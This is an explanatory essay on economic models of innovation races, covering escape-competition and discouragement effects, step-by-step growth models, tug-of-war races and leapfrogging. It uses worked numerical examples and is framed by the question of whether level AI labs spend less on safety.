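# Escape-competition and discouragement effects in close innovation races, and what they imply for AI safety spending

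## What economists mean by competition, innovation and a close race

Do AI labs that are level with each other spend less on safety than labs with a clear gap between them? Economists have argued over a closely related question since the 1940s: whether tougher competition makes firms do more research or less. An AI lab here is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that builds the most capable AI models. Safety spending is the money, staff, computing power or time that a lab gives to making its models less likely to cause harm.

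A close race between AI labs could lead to less safety testing or more. A lab with a rival close behind may cut testing short to release first. But a lab that has fallen far behind may do the same to catch up, while two level labs may keep testing because each fears losing the market to the other after an accident. Economic models explain why a firm speeds up or slows down when a rival draws level, which we need to understand before considering safety.

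"Less" is also ambiguous, because it can refer to the amount spent on safety or to safety's share of the budget. Suppose a lab raises its safety budget from $50 million to $100 million while its total budget grows from $500 million to $2 billion. Its safety spending has doubled, but the share has fallen from 10% to 5%. Whether $100 million is enough is a separate question that depends on how dangerous the lab's models have become in the meantime.

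### Schumpeter's claim and Arrow's reply

In *The Process of Creative Destruction*, part of a book first published in 1942, the economist Joseph Schumpeter (1950) described capitalism as a process in which new products and methods keep destroying old ones. Firms innovate for the profit that success brings. Under perfect competition, with many sellers and free entry, rivals copy a new product at once and push its price down to the cost of making it, so the innovator never earns back what it spent on research. Schumpeter concluded that new methods are "hardly conceivable with perfect — and perfectly prompt — competition from the start".

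The word "prompt" is important there, because Schumpeter's point was that nobody will pay for the research unless somebody enjoys a period without imitators. Griffith and Van Reenen (2021) note in their survey of the field, *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation*, that the patent system rests on the same reasoning. Schumpeter still thought that a firm could keep a monopoly position only by alertness and energy, and he allowed that a cartel covering the whole economy might sabotage all progress. He also thought that competition from new products mattered far more than competition over the price of old ones.

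Kenneth Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, argued that the incentive to innovate depends on profit after innovating minus profit before it, not on the size of the prize alone. A monopolist that earns $30 million a year, and would earn $50 million with an invention that lowers its cost per unit, gains $20 million. An independent inventor could instead license the same invention to a competitive industry. If the cost saving is large enough, the inventor can set a royalty that brings the industry's price up to what a monopolist would charge, and so collect the whole $50 million. The inventor has the stronger incentive because it had no existing profits to give up.

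Arrow proved that even for smaller inventions, an inventor who licenses to a competitive industry gains more than a monopolist would. The royalty cannot exceed the cost saving, because firms would then keep using the old method. But the inventor collects that saving on everything the competitive industry sells, which is more than a monopolist would sell. Economists call the monopolist's weaker incentive the replacement effect, because a monopolist that innovates partly replaces its own profits.

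Arrow's argument depends on two assumptions. He set aside the difficulty of protecting an invention from copying, which was what worried Schumpeter, and he assumed that under monopoly only the monopolist can invent. If an outsider might get the invention instead, the ranking can reverse, as Richard Gilbert and David Newbery showed in 1982 in work that Griffith and Van Reenen summarise. Suppose the monopolist earns $50 million if it secures the invention, but each firm earns $15 million if the outsider gets it and enters the market. The monopolist would pay up to the $35 million difference to keep the outsider out, while the outsider would pay at most $15 million to enter.

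Shapiro (2012), in *Competition and Innovation*, argues that Schumpeter's and Arrow's views are compatible, and this seems right. A firm has a strong reason to innovate when it could win profitable sales it does not already have and can stop rivals from immediately copying the result. Schumpeter wrote about the profit a firm earns after innovating, while Arrow drew attention to the profit it earns before. Tougher competition can reduce both, so its effect on the incentive to innovate depends on which it reduces more.

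In an example with invented numbers, two firms sell rival products. Each earns the following profit, in millions of dollars a year, depending on whether its technology is behind, tied with or ahead of the other's.

| Position | Mild competition | Tough competition |
|---|---|---|
| Behind | 5 | 0 |
| Tied | 30 | 5 |
| Ahead | 70 | 60 |

Tough competition lowers a firm's profit in every position. But a tied firm that pulls ahead gains 40 under mild competition and 55 under tough competition, because the profit from staying level falls by 25 and the profit from leading falls by only 10. A firm that is behind gains 25 by drawing level under mild competition but only 5 under tough competition, not counting the value of a chance to lead later.

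The escape-competition effect is the extra research that tied firms do when competition gets tougher, because tougher competition cuts the profit from staying level by more than the profit from leading. The discouragement effect is the tendency of a firm that is behind to invest less because catching up is unlikely or would bring little profit. When tougher competition causes this discouragement, economists call it the Schumpeterian effect.

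Tougher competition need not widen the gap between the two profits in Arrow's subtraction. If it had cut the leader's profit to 25 instead of 60, pulling ahead would have been worth only 20, and tied firms would have done less research too. *Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation* (Aghion, Harris and colleagues, 2000) gives a reason to expect the gap to widen. In a more competitive industry, customers move more readily to the firm with the better or cheaper product, so the leader's profit grows relative to everyone else's. In the paper's model, tougher competition can even raise the leader's profit outright, especially when the lead is large.

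### Steps, innovation rates and strategies

The example assumed that a follower must draw level with the leader before it can take the lead. Economists call this step-by-step innovation. The alternative is leapfrogging, in which a follower, or a newcomer with no product, passes the leader in a single move. A lab that went from third place to first with one training run would be leapfrogging.

The choice between these assumptions affects whether tougher competition can encourage innovation. In most of the growth models that followed Schumpeter, outsiders make the innovations. An outsider earns nothing until it succeeds, so Arrow's subtraction takes away zero, and tougher competition can only shrink the prize. In step-by-step models, the innovating firms already earn profits, and they can also be tied, which is when they have competition to escape. The step-by-step assumption need not hold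 exactly. In the 2000 model, a follower can close a lead of any size with one innovation but needs another to go in front, and Aghion and colleagues report that their results would survive, with minor changes, if a successful follower came out slightly ahead instead of exactly level.

The timing of research success is uncertain, so the models describe a firm's progress by its innovation rate, or hazard rate, which is its chance of success per unit of time. At a rate of 0.5 a year, a firm has about a 4% chance of success in any given month and a 39% chance within a year, and it waits two years on average. In the models, a firm that has tried for three years without success is no closer to it than one that began yesterday. If two tied firms each work at a rate of 0.5, their combined rate is 1, so the tie lasts a year on average.

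Firms raise their rate of innovation by paying for more research, and each further increase costs more than the last. *Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005), the paper behind the best-known version of the theory, assumes that the cost rises with the square of the rate, so a firm that doubles its rate pays four times as much.

In these models, a firm decides how fast to go by looking only at the state of the race, meaning how large the gap is and whether the firm is ahead or behind. It ignores the date and the rival's past conduct. Economists call such a plan a Markov strategy, and they like it because it keeps the mathematics manageable. But a firm using one cannot follow the rule "I will hold back as long as you do", because that would mean reacting to what the rival did earlier. Real companies can make such bargains, or at least try to, but the models rule them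 out by assumption, which is an important limitation when applying them to AI labs.

### Intensity, closeness and number

People who say that competition between AI labs is increasing may mean that customers switch more easily, that the labs' models have become equally good, or that there are more labs. Shapiro complains that economists also use "more competition" to mean different things in their research, including closer substitutes, easier imitation and less concentrated sales. As a result, he says, policymakers pick up slogans such as "competition discourages innovation" that apply to only one of these meanings.

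It helps to distinguish the intensity of competition, the closeness of a race and the number of rivals. Competition is more intense when tied firms keep less profit, and a race is closer when the technological gap between rivals is smaller.

In the 2005 model, the intensity of competition can change while the closeness of the race stays the same. When one of an industry's two firms is ahead, it earns a profit of, say, 100, and the follower earns nothing. When they are tied, each earns a fraction of that 100, and the fraction depends on how far they avoid undercutting each other. Aghion and colleagues define intensity, written Δ, as one minus this fraction.

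- With perfect collusion, the tied firms split the leader's profit and earn 50 each, so Δ is 1/2.
- If collusion partly breaks down and they earn 20 each, Δ is 0.8.
- If they undercut each other until price equals cost, they earn nothing and Δ is 1.

The technological gap is zero in every line of that list, but the reward for breaking the tie rises from 50 to 80 to 100. Δ is this reward as a fraction of the leader's profit. If Δ stays at 0.8 and one firm innovates, the two firms are no longer close, but the intensity of competition is unchanged because they would still earn 20 each if they were tied again.

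Collusion is only one way to represent the intensity of competition. In the 2000 model, competition is more intense when customers more readily substitute one firm's product for the other's. If they do not substitute at all, each firm takes half of what they spend whatever its costs are, and neither has any reason to improve. If the products are identical, tied firms earn nothing. In both this model and the collusion model, two firms can be exactly level at any intensity of competition.

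Competition can be weak even in a close race. Two labs might have equally capable models and loyal customers who rarely compare them, so being level doesn't reduce either lab's profits very much. Competition can also be intense when one lab is far ahead. The question about safety spending concerns closeness, because it compares labs that are level with labs that are far apart. The most famous finding in this literature, that innovation first rises and then falls as competition increases, is about intensity, so it doesn't directly apply to close races. Intensity and closeness do influence each other, since intensity affects how hard tied firms and followers work, and so how long rivals stay level.

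In ordinary speech, "more competition" can mean that a market has more firms or that their products are closer substitutes. Vives (2008), in *Innovation and Competitive Pressure*, found that adding firms tends to lower what each one spends on cutting its costs, whereas making their products closer substitutes raises it, as long as average demand for each product does not shrink. One explanation for the first result is that a firm with more rivals sells fewer units, so it gains less from saving a dollar on each.

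Counting firms is also a poor way to judge how hard they compete. Griffith and Van Reenen point out that the number of firms and their profit margins both result from deeper causes, such as customers' tastes and barriers to entry. Shapiro adds that a firm that wins a hard-fought race may end up with most of the market, so somebody who measures concentration afterwards will wrongly infer that there was little rivalry. The two-firm models cannot directly show how a fourth or fifth AI lab would change the behaviour of the others. Aghion and colleagues call their two-firm assumption strong because it leaves out competition from new entrants, and they can only presume that entry would reinforce their results.

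The models grew out of *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) and the growth theory of Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared half of the 2025 Nobel prize in economics (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2025). *Racing with Uncertainty* showed that a leader tries harder than a follower and that efforts rise as the gap between them narrows. The models contain no safety variable, since a firm chooses only its price and how hard to do research.

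## Why tied firms speed up and followers slow down in the growth model

In the 2005 model of Aghion and colleagues, the economy has many industries, each with two firms that make identical products. Customers spend a fixed amount a year, set to 1, on each industry's product, whatever the price, and buy from the cheaper firm. Each innovation moves a firm up one step, and every step divides its cost of making a unit by the same number.

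Suppose each step halves costs and one firm is a step ahead. The leader sets its price at the follower's unit cost, so the follower cannot undercut it without selling at a loss. The leader makes all the sales, and the follower earns nothing. The leader's revenue is 1 and its production costs are 0.5, so its profit, π₁, is 0.5. If the firms are tied, each earns (1 − Δ)π₁, where Δ is the intensity of competition. This is 0.25 under perfect collusion (Δ = 1/2) and zero when competition is toughest (Δ = 1).

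Aghion and colleagues assume that a leader and a follower never collude, so only the tied firms' profit depends on Δ. The gain from breaking a tie is therefore Δπ₁, which by construction rises as competition gets tougher.

A firm pays n²/2 a year to innovate at rate n. A follower can also copy the leader at no cost, which happens at rate h, so it catches up at a total rate of n + h. If h is 0.3 per year, a follower that does no research still catches up after three years and four months on average.

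The leader does no research at all, because the gap in the model can never exceed one step. If the leader innovates again, the follower automatically learns the leader's previous technology and stays one step behind. Profits depend only on the gap, so the leader would pay for research without earning more. This result describes real leaders poorly, and it is the opposite of what Harris and Vickers found when they let a leader pull further ahead. Aghion and colleagues accepted the one-step limit because it gave them exact formulas, which they could not get with larger gaps.

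### What each position is worth

A firm's choice of effort depends on how much better off it would be one step up. Let V₁, V₀ and V₋₁ be the value of being ahead, tied and behind. Each is the sum of all the profits a firm can expect from that position onwards, minus its research costs, with later money discounted at a rate r a year. Write n₀ for the effort of each tied firm and n₋₁ for the follower's. Then:

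r V₁ = π₁ − (n₋₁ + h)(V₁ − V₀)

r V₀ = (1 − Δ)π₁ + n₀(V₁ − V₀) − n₀(V₀ − V₋₁) − n₀²/2

r V₋₁ = (n₋₁ + h)(V₀ − V₋₁) − n₋₁²/2

The left side of each equation is the yearly return an owner would demand on an asset of that value, and the right side is what the position yields. A leader earns π₁ but loses V₁ − V₀ if the follower catches up, which happens at the rate n₋₁ + h. A tied firm earns a smaller profit and pays for research. It gains if it pulls ahead and loses if its rival does so first. The rival's effort is also n₀ because the two tied firms are alike. A follower has no income, so its value comes entirely from the prospect of catching up.

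Each firm raises its effort until a little more would cost as much as it brings in. With a research cost of n²/2, the cost of a small increase in the rate is n times that increase. The benefit to a tied firm is V₁ − V₀ times the increase. So:

n₀ = V₁ − V₀ and n₋₁ = V₀ − V₋₁

In other words, effort equals the value of the next step. To find n₀, subtract the equation for tied firms from the equation for the leader and replace the differences in value with efforts. The result is:

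n₀²/2 + (r + h)n₀ = Δπ₁

The right side is the immediate gain in profit from breaking the tie. On the left, a higher copying rate lowers a tied firm's effort because a lead won't last as long. The follower's effort drops out because a leader risks losing n₀ in value at the rate n₋₁, a tied firm risks losing n₋₁ in value at the rate n₀, and these expected losses cancel.

The same subtraction for the follower gives:

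n₋₁²/2 + (r + h + n₀)n₋₁ = (1 − Δ)π₁ + n₀²/2

Aghion and colleagues solve both equations for the case where firms do not discount at all, so that profit in ten years counts as much as profit today:

n₀ = √(h² + 2Δπ₁) − h

n₋₁ = √(h² + n₀² + 2π₁) − h − n₀

Their first proposition follows from these formulas. Tied firms' effort rises with Δ, which is the escape-competition effect. The follower's effort depends on Δ only through n₀. A larger n₀ increases the square root by less than it increases the amount subtracted from it, so the follower's effort falls, which is the Schumpeterian effect. In simulations, Aghion and colleagues found that their results also hold when firms discount the future.

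The equations also imply that a tied firm always works harder than a follower in the same industry, whatever the intensity of competition, copying rate or discount rate. If the follower worked equally hard, the left side of its equation would equal Δπ₁ + n₀². The right side is smaller than that because Δ is at least 1/2, so the follower must be working less. This result holds only in a model where gaps never exceed one step.

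### The prize beyond drawing level

When competition is toughest, a follower that catches up earns no profit while the firms are tied. With π₁ = 0.5 and h = 0.3, it still does research at a rate of 0.24. Under perfect collusion, catching up would earn it 0.25 a year, and it does research at a rate of 0.38.

The follower keeps doing research because only a tied firm can take the lead. The right side of its equation contains two rewards for catching up. The first, (1 − Δ)π₁, is the profit it earns as soon as it draws level. The second, n₀²/2, is the value of a tied firm's chance to take the lead, minus the cost of the research. As Δ rises from 0.5 to 1, the first reward falls from 0.25 to zero, but the second rises from 0.11 to 0.28.

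Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues (2014) call this second influence the anticipated escape-competition effect in *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation*. A follower anticipates that once it draws level, it will want to escape the tie. Tougher competition increases what it would then gain by escaping, which partly offsets the lower profit from drawing level.

The reward for pulling ahead comes only after the follower has drawn level, so an impatient follower gives it less weight. With the same π₁ and h, the follower's effort changes as follows when competition goes from its weakest to its toughest:

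| Discount rate a year | Follower's effort at Δ = 0.5 | Follower's effort at Δ = 1 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 37% |
| 0.3 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 54% |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 79% |

At a discount rate of 0.3, a dollar a year from now is worth 74 cents today, and at a rate of 1 it is worth 37 cents. The most impatient follower in the table almost stops doing research when competition is toughest. A chance that the race will soon end has the same effect as impatience, so a follower that expects little time to profit from a lead should also be more easily discouraged from doing research.

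Patience also affects how strongly tied firms respond to competition. Going from the weakest to the toughest competition adds 0.28 to a tied firm's effort at a discount rate of zero but only 0.16 at a rate of 1. Aghion and colleagues therefore predict a weaker escape-competition effect among impatient firms, which is correct for the absolute increase. But the impatient firm's effort rises by a larger percentage, 89% against 59% for the patient firm, because it does so little research to begin with.

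The equations in the 2014 paper rule out its suggestion that tougher competition could make a very patient follower work harder, with the anticipated effect outweighing the discouragement. Once the follower draws level, it faces a rival that is just as eager to escape, and it may soon be behind again. The n₀ on the left side of the follower's equation represents that risk. The equation for tied firms lets us rewrite the right side as π₁ − (r + h)n₀, which never rises with n₀. Tougher competition raises n₀, so the follower must work less however patient it is, although patience weakens the discouragement.

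### How often firms are tied

Tied firms increase their effort and followers reduce theirs, so the effect on total innovation depends on how much time an industry spends in each state.

An industry in this model goes round in a cycle. Two tied firms compete until one pulls ahead, the other eventually catches up, and they are tied again. Each tied firm succeeds at the rate n₀, so a tie lasts 1/(2n₀) years on average. A gap lasts 1/(n₋₁ + h) years. The share of time that firms are tied is the average length of a tie divided by the length of the whole cycle:

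share of time tied = (n₋₁ + h)/(2n₀ + n₋₁ + h)

Aghion and colleagues count both moves in the cycle as innovations, the one that breaks the tie and the one that restores it. Total innovation is therefore two divided by the length of the cycle:

total innovation = 4n₀(n₋₁ + h)/(2n₀ + n₋₁ + h)

Only the move that breaks a tie produces technology new to both firms, so the industry's best technology advances at half this rate.

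The table gives the results for π₁ = 0.5 and h = 0.3, without discounting.

| | Δ = 0.5 | Δ = 0.725 | Δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort of each tied firm | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Effort of a follower | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Average length of a tie, in years | 1.07 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Average length of a gap, in years | 1.48 | 1.66 | 1.86 |
| Share of time tied | 42% | 33% | 27% |
| Total innovation a year | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.790 |
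| Average research spending by the two firms together, a year | 0.133 | 0.152 | 0.168 |

When Δ rises from 0.5 to 0.725, ties get shorter by 0.24 years and gaps get longer by 0.18 years, so the cycle speeds up and innovation increases. When Δ rises from 0.725 to 1, ties get shorter by only 0.16 years and gaps get longer by 0.20 years, so the cycle slows down and innovation decreases, producing the inverted U.

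Aghion and colleagues attribute the turn to the composition effect, in which tougher competition changes how often firms are tied. In their model, firms are tied most of the time when competition is weak, so the escape-competition effect dominates, but when competition is intense, one firm is behind most of the time and the discouragement of followers dominates.

This explanation is right about the direction but exaggerates the amounts. Firms in the example are tied only 42% of the time even under perfect collusion. According to the formulas, for any values of π₁ and h, total innovation rises with competition as long as firms are tied more than a third of the time, and falls once they are tied less than that. For any combination of π₁ and h that produces an inverted U, firms are tied at most about 51% of the time.

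The hump is also shallow. Total innovation rises by 2.4% to its peak, then falls by 1.7%. From the lowest level of competition to the highest, tied firms increase their effort by 59% and followers cut theirs by 37%, yet total innovation changes by less than 1%. Someone looking only at the total could easily conclude that competition had no effect.

Research spending rises by 26% over the same range, although total innovation hardly changes. Tough competition concentrates research in short bursts while firms are tied, and these bursts are expensive because the cost of research rises with the square of the innovation rate. Average profit per firm, after research costs, falls from 0.18 to 0.10 a year.

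At Δ = 1, a tied firm earns no profit and spends 0.28 a year on research, so it loses money until the tie ends. It covers the loss with what it earns when it is ahead. The model assumes that the firm can always find financing. If investors cut funding to both firms during a long tie, the escape-competition effect would be weaker than the formulas imply.

### When the inverted U disappears

Aghion and colleagues give the conditions for an inverted U in their second proposition. When π₁ = 0.5, the copying rate must be between about 0.14 and 0.47.

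If copying is slower than that, firms are tied less than a third of the time even when they collude perfectly, and tougher competition reduces total innovation from the start. With no copying, total innovation falls by 9% between the weakest and the toughest competition. If copying is faster than h = 0.47, followers catch up so quickly that firms are tied more than a third of the time even at Δ = 1, and total innovation keeps rising as competition gets tougher. Between these two copying rates, total innovation peaks at an intermediate level of competition. As copying gets easier, the peak gets higher and moves towards tougher competition, from Δ = 0.58 when h = 0.2 to Δ = 0.88 when h = 0.4.

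Gilbert, Riis and Riis (2017), in *Stepwise Innovation by an Oligopoly*, found the same pattern when they gave followers cheaper research instead of a chance to copy for free. Without that help, total innovation in a two-firm industry fell by about 10% as Δ went from 0.55 to 0.95. When followers' research cost 60% less, innovation rose by about 5% between a Δ of 0.6 and 0.75, levelled off and then declined. With a much larger cost reduction, it rose throughout. So a shallow hump that appears only when followers get moderate help is not unique to the 2005 model's treatment of copying.

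*From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025), the Nobel Prize's background paper for general readers, states the result much less cautiously. According to the paper, Aghion and Howitt's theory shows that market concentration can be either too high or too low for innovation. Concentration there means how many companies compete, whereas the 2005 model varies only how far two firms collude.

Gilbert and colleagues extended the model to any number of firms, each either at the frontier or one step behind. When a frontier firm innovates, all the others end up one step behind it, including those that were level with it. If the firms sell identical products, as in the 2005 model, adding rivals raises total innovation even when followers get no help, although making two firms compete harder reduces it in that case.

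A likely reason is that each firm in a larger group has less profit to protect, so it gains more by breaking away even if collusion remains perfect. When two firms collude perfectly, each keeps half of the leader's profit and would gain the other half by breaking away. With three firms, each keeps a third and would gain two thirds.

The result changes again if the products are imperfect substitutes. With two firms, total innovation increases about fourfold as the products go from poor substitutes to close ones. But as the number of firms grows, innovation first rises and then falls, peaking at three firms when the products are moderately close substitutes and at five when they are very close. Going from three firms to two reduces total innovation by 16% in the first case and 20% in the second.

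Gilbert and colleagues conclude that predictions about tougher competition between two firms do not carry over to a change in the number of firms.

Sedgley (2023), in *Step by Step Innovation without Mutually Exclusive Patenting*, objects to a different assumption in the 2005 model, that only one tied firm can win the next step because the other becomes a follower as soon as its rival succeeds. Sedgley argues that the only justification for this assumption is that it makes the mathematics manageable. When he allowed both firms to succeed, the model no longer predicted the inverted U.

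How much this matters depends on how quickly one firm's success changes the other's position. In a continuous-time model where the rival becomes a follower at once, two firms almost never succeed at the same moment. But research projects last months or years, so two AI labs whose training runs overlap can both move up a step and remain tied.

Sedgley also found that patents would undercount the innovations of tied firms. Under a narrow set of conditions, patent data could therefore show an inverted U even when total innovation doesn't. Patents presumably also miss free copying. If copying is left out, the total in the worked example is 0.61 at Δ = 0.5, 0.60 at Δ = 0.725 and 0.57 at Δ = 1, so nearly all of the rising part disappears. Both points matter for the British data in the 2005 paper, which measure innovation by patents.

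In the two-firm model, the effects on tied firms and on followers hold at every copying rate. The inverted U is less robust because it requires both these effects and the right balance between the time firms spend tied and the time they spend apart.

### Closeness as a result of competition

Tough competition makes ties rarer. Tied firms work harder to break a tie that earns them nothing, and followers work less to catch up, so in the example the share of time tied falls from 42% to 27%. Aghion and colleagues state as a separate proposition that the average technological gap in an industry grows as competition intensifies.

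Economists often measure competition by profit margins, and Aghion and colleagues prove that in their model one minus the average margin always rises with Δ. But the average combines margins when firms are tied with margins when one is ahead, weighted by how often each happens. A change in the average therefore reflects how close firms are as well as how intensely they compete.

It can also mislead a researcher who compares industries into concluding that close rivals spend less on research. With the example's values of π₁ and h, firms in an industry with perfect collusion are level more often than firms in one with the toughest competition, 42% of the time against 27%, and they spend less on research, 0.133 a year against 0.168.

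Within each industry, though, the two firms together spend more when they are tied than when one is behind. In the collusive industry, they spend 0.22 a year when tied and 0.07 when one is behind. In the competitive industry, the figures are 0.55 and 0.03, or about twenty times as much in a tie. Comparing the two industries is misleading because weak competition both prolongs ties and reduces the reward for breaking them. To isolate the effect of closeness, a researcher has to compare tied and untied firms at the same intensity of competition, preferably where something other than the firms' own past effort determined the gap between them.

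## When firms far behind give up

In the one-step model, tough competition makes a follower cut its research but not stop it, because a single success is always enough to catch up. A follower that needs several successes has much less reason to invest in research.

Suppose that drawing level is worth $100 million to a follower, which earns nothing until then. The leader wins the race outright at a rate of 0.5 a year, so the follower has two years on average. Research at rate n costs 50n² million dollars a year, and the follower does not discount the future. One step behind, its expected reward after research costs, F₁, satisfies

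0.5F₁ = n(100 − F₁) − 50n²

The left side of the equation is the follower's expected yearly loss from the chance that the leader wins, and the right side is its gain from research. The follower's best effort is n = (100 − F₁)/100, and substituting this into the equation gives F₁ = 38.2. When the follower is two steps behind, a success only brings it to F₁, so its expected reward comes from the same equation with 38.2 in place of 100.

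| | One step behind | Two steps behind | Three steps behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| Research spending a year, $ million | 19.1 | 4.4 | 0.3 |
| Chance of drawing level in time | 55% | 21% | 3% |
| Expected reward after research costs, $ million | 38.2 | 8.7 | 0.6 |

When a firm needs two successes instead of one to draw level, its expected reward falls by 77%. Its chance of drawing level falls by more than half, and research costs use up 58% of its expected winnings instead of 31%.

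The follower in this example never stops research entirely, because the first bit of research costs almost nothing. If it also had to pay $6 million a year to keep a research team together, it would still expect to make $33 million when one step behind, but it would expect a loss when two steps behind and would quit.

### Why effort peaks when rivals are level

The leader's speed is fixed in that example. In the main model of *Racing with Uncertainty*, both firms choose their effort, and only the gap between them matters. Economists call this kind of race a tug-of-war, because a success by one firm cancels a success by the other.

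A small tug-of-war reproduces Harris and Vickers's results. Let $100 million go to the first firm that gets three steps ahead, with the same research costs as before and no discounting. Write nₖ for the effort of a firm that is k steps ahead, with k negative for a firm that is behind. Effort is again proportional to the value of the next step, and the value equations reduce to

nₖ² = 2n₋ₖnₖ₋₁

Setting k to 0, 1, −1 and 2 in turn gives every effort as a fraction of n₀, the effort of a tied firm. The steps from certain defeat to certain victory must add up to the whole prize, which determines n₀.

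| Size of the lead | Leader's effort | Follower's effort | Leader's chance of making the next advance | Leader's expected reward, $ million | Follower's expected reward, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (tied) | 0.32 | 0.32 | 50% | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 67% | 52 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 80% | 84 | 0.5 |

Two firms together spend $10.1 million a year on research when they are tied, but only $1.3 million when one is two steps ahead. For a tied firm, the next step is worth $32 million, and losing it to its rival would cost almost $16 million. For a firm two steps behind, the next step is worth only $4 million, because the firm would still be behind after taking it.

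The leader outspends the follower because it gains more from a success. A leader that moves from one step ahead to two has nearly won the race, while a follower that draws level still faces an expensive contest that it may lose.

Harris and Vickers found the same pattern in a second model, where each firm's own progress matters as well as the gap between them, but only under certain conditions. *Racing Under Uncertainty*, a later version in which progress is continuous and the firms may be unequal, finds discouragement in the cases it solves exactly. In *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026), each win in a tug-of-war strengthens the winner's incentive relative to the loser's, and a contestant that falls far enough behind gives up completely. The leader then wins the remaining rounds with little effort.

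### Whether a gap grows or closes

Budd, Harris and Vickers (1993) asked in *A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly* whether a leader tends to pull away. They found that several effects influence the gap between the two firms, but that it tends to move towards whatever size gives them the larger joint payoff.

In the tug-of-war above, the two firms together expect to keep $41 million of the prize when they are tied, $57 million when the lead is one step and $85 million when it is two steps. The prize is the same in every case, so the whole difference comes from lower research spending. The leader is therefore more likely to extend its lead than to lose it.

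Profits from selling products can favour either a lasting lead or a close race. In the earlier example of tough competition, a leader earned 60, tied firms earned 5 each and a follower earned nothing. A leader that lets its rival catch up loses 55, while the rival gains only 5, so the leader has far more reason to protect its lead than the rival has to close the gap. If a leader instead earns 50, tied firms earn 30 each and a follower still earns nothing, the leader loses 20 when the rival catches up and the rival gains 30, which favours a close race.

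The first case is probably more common. Aghion and colleagues proved in the 2000 model that tied firms earn less in total than a leader and a follower, unless the firms face no competition at all. Budd and colleagues represented the state of competition abstractly, without a product market. Steinmetz (2008) reports in *Competition, Innovation and the Effect of Knowledge Accumulation* that their model usually ends with one firm becoming more and more dominant.

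### When one success closes any gap

The 2000 model lets the gap grow without limit, but a distant follower doesn't necessarily give up, because it can close the whole gap with one success. Leaving aside a constant for the cost of research, the efforts are:

leader k steps ahead: Vₖ₊₁ − Vₖ

follower k steps behind: V₀ − V₋ₖ

A leader that innovates gains the value of one more step, while a follower that innovates regains the value of every step it has lost. If each innovation is very small and competition is less than perfect, each step is worth about the same. Leaders and tied firms then work about equally hard, but followers work harder the further they fall behind instead of becoming discouraged, so a follower four steps behind works about four times as hard as a follower one step behind.

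Under perfect competition, a follower does almost no research when innovation steps are tiny. It would earn nothing by drawing level with the leader, and the lead it might take next would be worth very little.

For larger steps, Aghion and colleagues solved the model by computer, choosing values to match American growth and research spending after the Second World War. Tied firms did more research than leaders because an extra step was worth most around a tie. As competition got tougher, followers' effort rose and then fell but, as in the one-step model, it did not reach zero.

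Catching up seems harder from ten steps behind than from one, so Aghion and colleagues tried a version of their model in which a follower's rate of catching up shrinks by a constant proportion with each extra step. Followers did less research, while leaders and tied firms did more because a lead was harder to erase. Ties became rarer, and tougher competition reduced growth in a wider range of cases.

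In Piazza and Zheng's model (*Innovate to Lead or Innovate to Prevail*, 2019), a follower one step behind can innovate at the same cost as the leader and overtake it, but a follower two steps behind stops trying. They give the example of James Watt's patent on the separate condenser, which kept other inventors' improved steam engines off the market for decades. Leaders do research to get two steps ahead and stop doing it once they are there.

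### Leapfrogging

Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), showed that a small lag can be enough to make a follower quit. In their first model, a firm's chance of making a discovery depends on how long it has been doing research, and if both firms stayed to the end, they would lose money. A rival that starts even slightly later drops out at once, although its chance of winning would be nearly as good as the leader's.

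The leader will be the first to reach the point where staying in the race is profitable whatever the other firm does. From then on, the rival can only lose money by continuing. Both firms can foresee this, so the rival has no reason to start. The argument works because the follower can never become the favourite to win.

Fudenberg and colleagues model research as a race with two stages. A follower that is lucky in the first stage can gain the better chance of winning, and the former leader may then quit. A follower may therefore find it worth competing, depending on the costs and chances of success.

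Secrecy can have a similar effect. In a third model, firms see each other's progress only after a delay, and in each period a firm can take one step, or two steps at more than twice the cost. Suppose a patent is worth $100 million, one step costs $8 million and two steps cost $20 million. The leader is one step from the finish and the follower is two. If the follower takes two steps while the leader takes one, they tie and each wins half the time. Under the paper's formulas, the leader takes two steps 60% of the time to guard against this, and the follower takes two steps 24% of the time and otherwise quits.

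In this model, a follower two or more steps behind always quits. As the delay shrinks to zero, so does the lead that is enough to drive a rival out.

Encaoua and Ulph's *Catching-up or leapfrogging* (2000) adds leapfrogging to the one-step growth model. A successful follower passes the leader with probability θ and otherwise draws level. In the paper's main example, raising θ from 0 to 1 increases the follower's effort from 0.74 to 1.02 and reduces a tied firm's effort from 1.73 to 0.99. The follower tries harder because it no longer has to pass through an unprofitable tie, while a tied firm tries less because it has less to gain from a lead it could lose in a single move.

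Tougher competition also raises the follower's effort when θ is high enough, because it makes leading more profitable relative to following. The discouragement effect in the one-step model therefore depends heavily on the rule that a follower must catch up before it can take the lead. The comparison is odd at θ = 1, however, because firms are never tied once one has taken the lead.

### Leaders who coast and followers who can wait

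A follower may also keep going because the leader slows down. Doraszelski (2003) points to the race to sequence the human genome, in which Celera Genomics started as the underdog and, by his account, beat the publicly funded Human Genome Project to a draft in 2000. Earlier multistage models could not explain this, because in them the firm behind gives way to the leader. He argues that these models omit the knowledge firms accumulate through research.

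Steinmetz added accumulated knowledge to a step-by-step model. A firm's chance of success depends on its current spending and on its stock of knowledge from past research, which fades over time. A leader with a large stock can spend less and still expect to succeed, so its effort falls as its lead grows, and the follower can catch up. In the model without this stock, the leader's effort rises with its lead and the follower's falls.

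If firms discount the future, effort cannot keep rising as the gap between them grows. Effort in a step-by-step race depends on the value of the next step, and all the steps together cannot be worth more than the best possible position. If the gap can grow without limit, further steps must eventually be worth almost nothing, so a distant leader and a distant follower both make almost no effort.

Piazza and Zheng found some evidence of coasting among American firms that led research-intensive industries at some point between 1962 and 2018. Once leaders had more than half the market or had led for at least ten years, their research effort declined as their position strengthened. But market share and years as leader are only rough measures of a technological lead.

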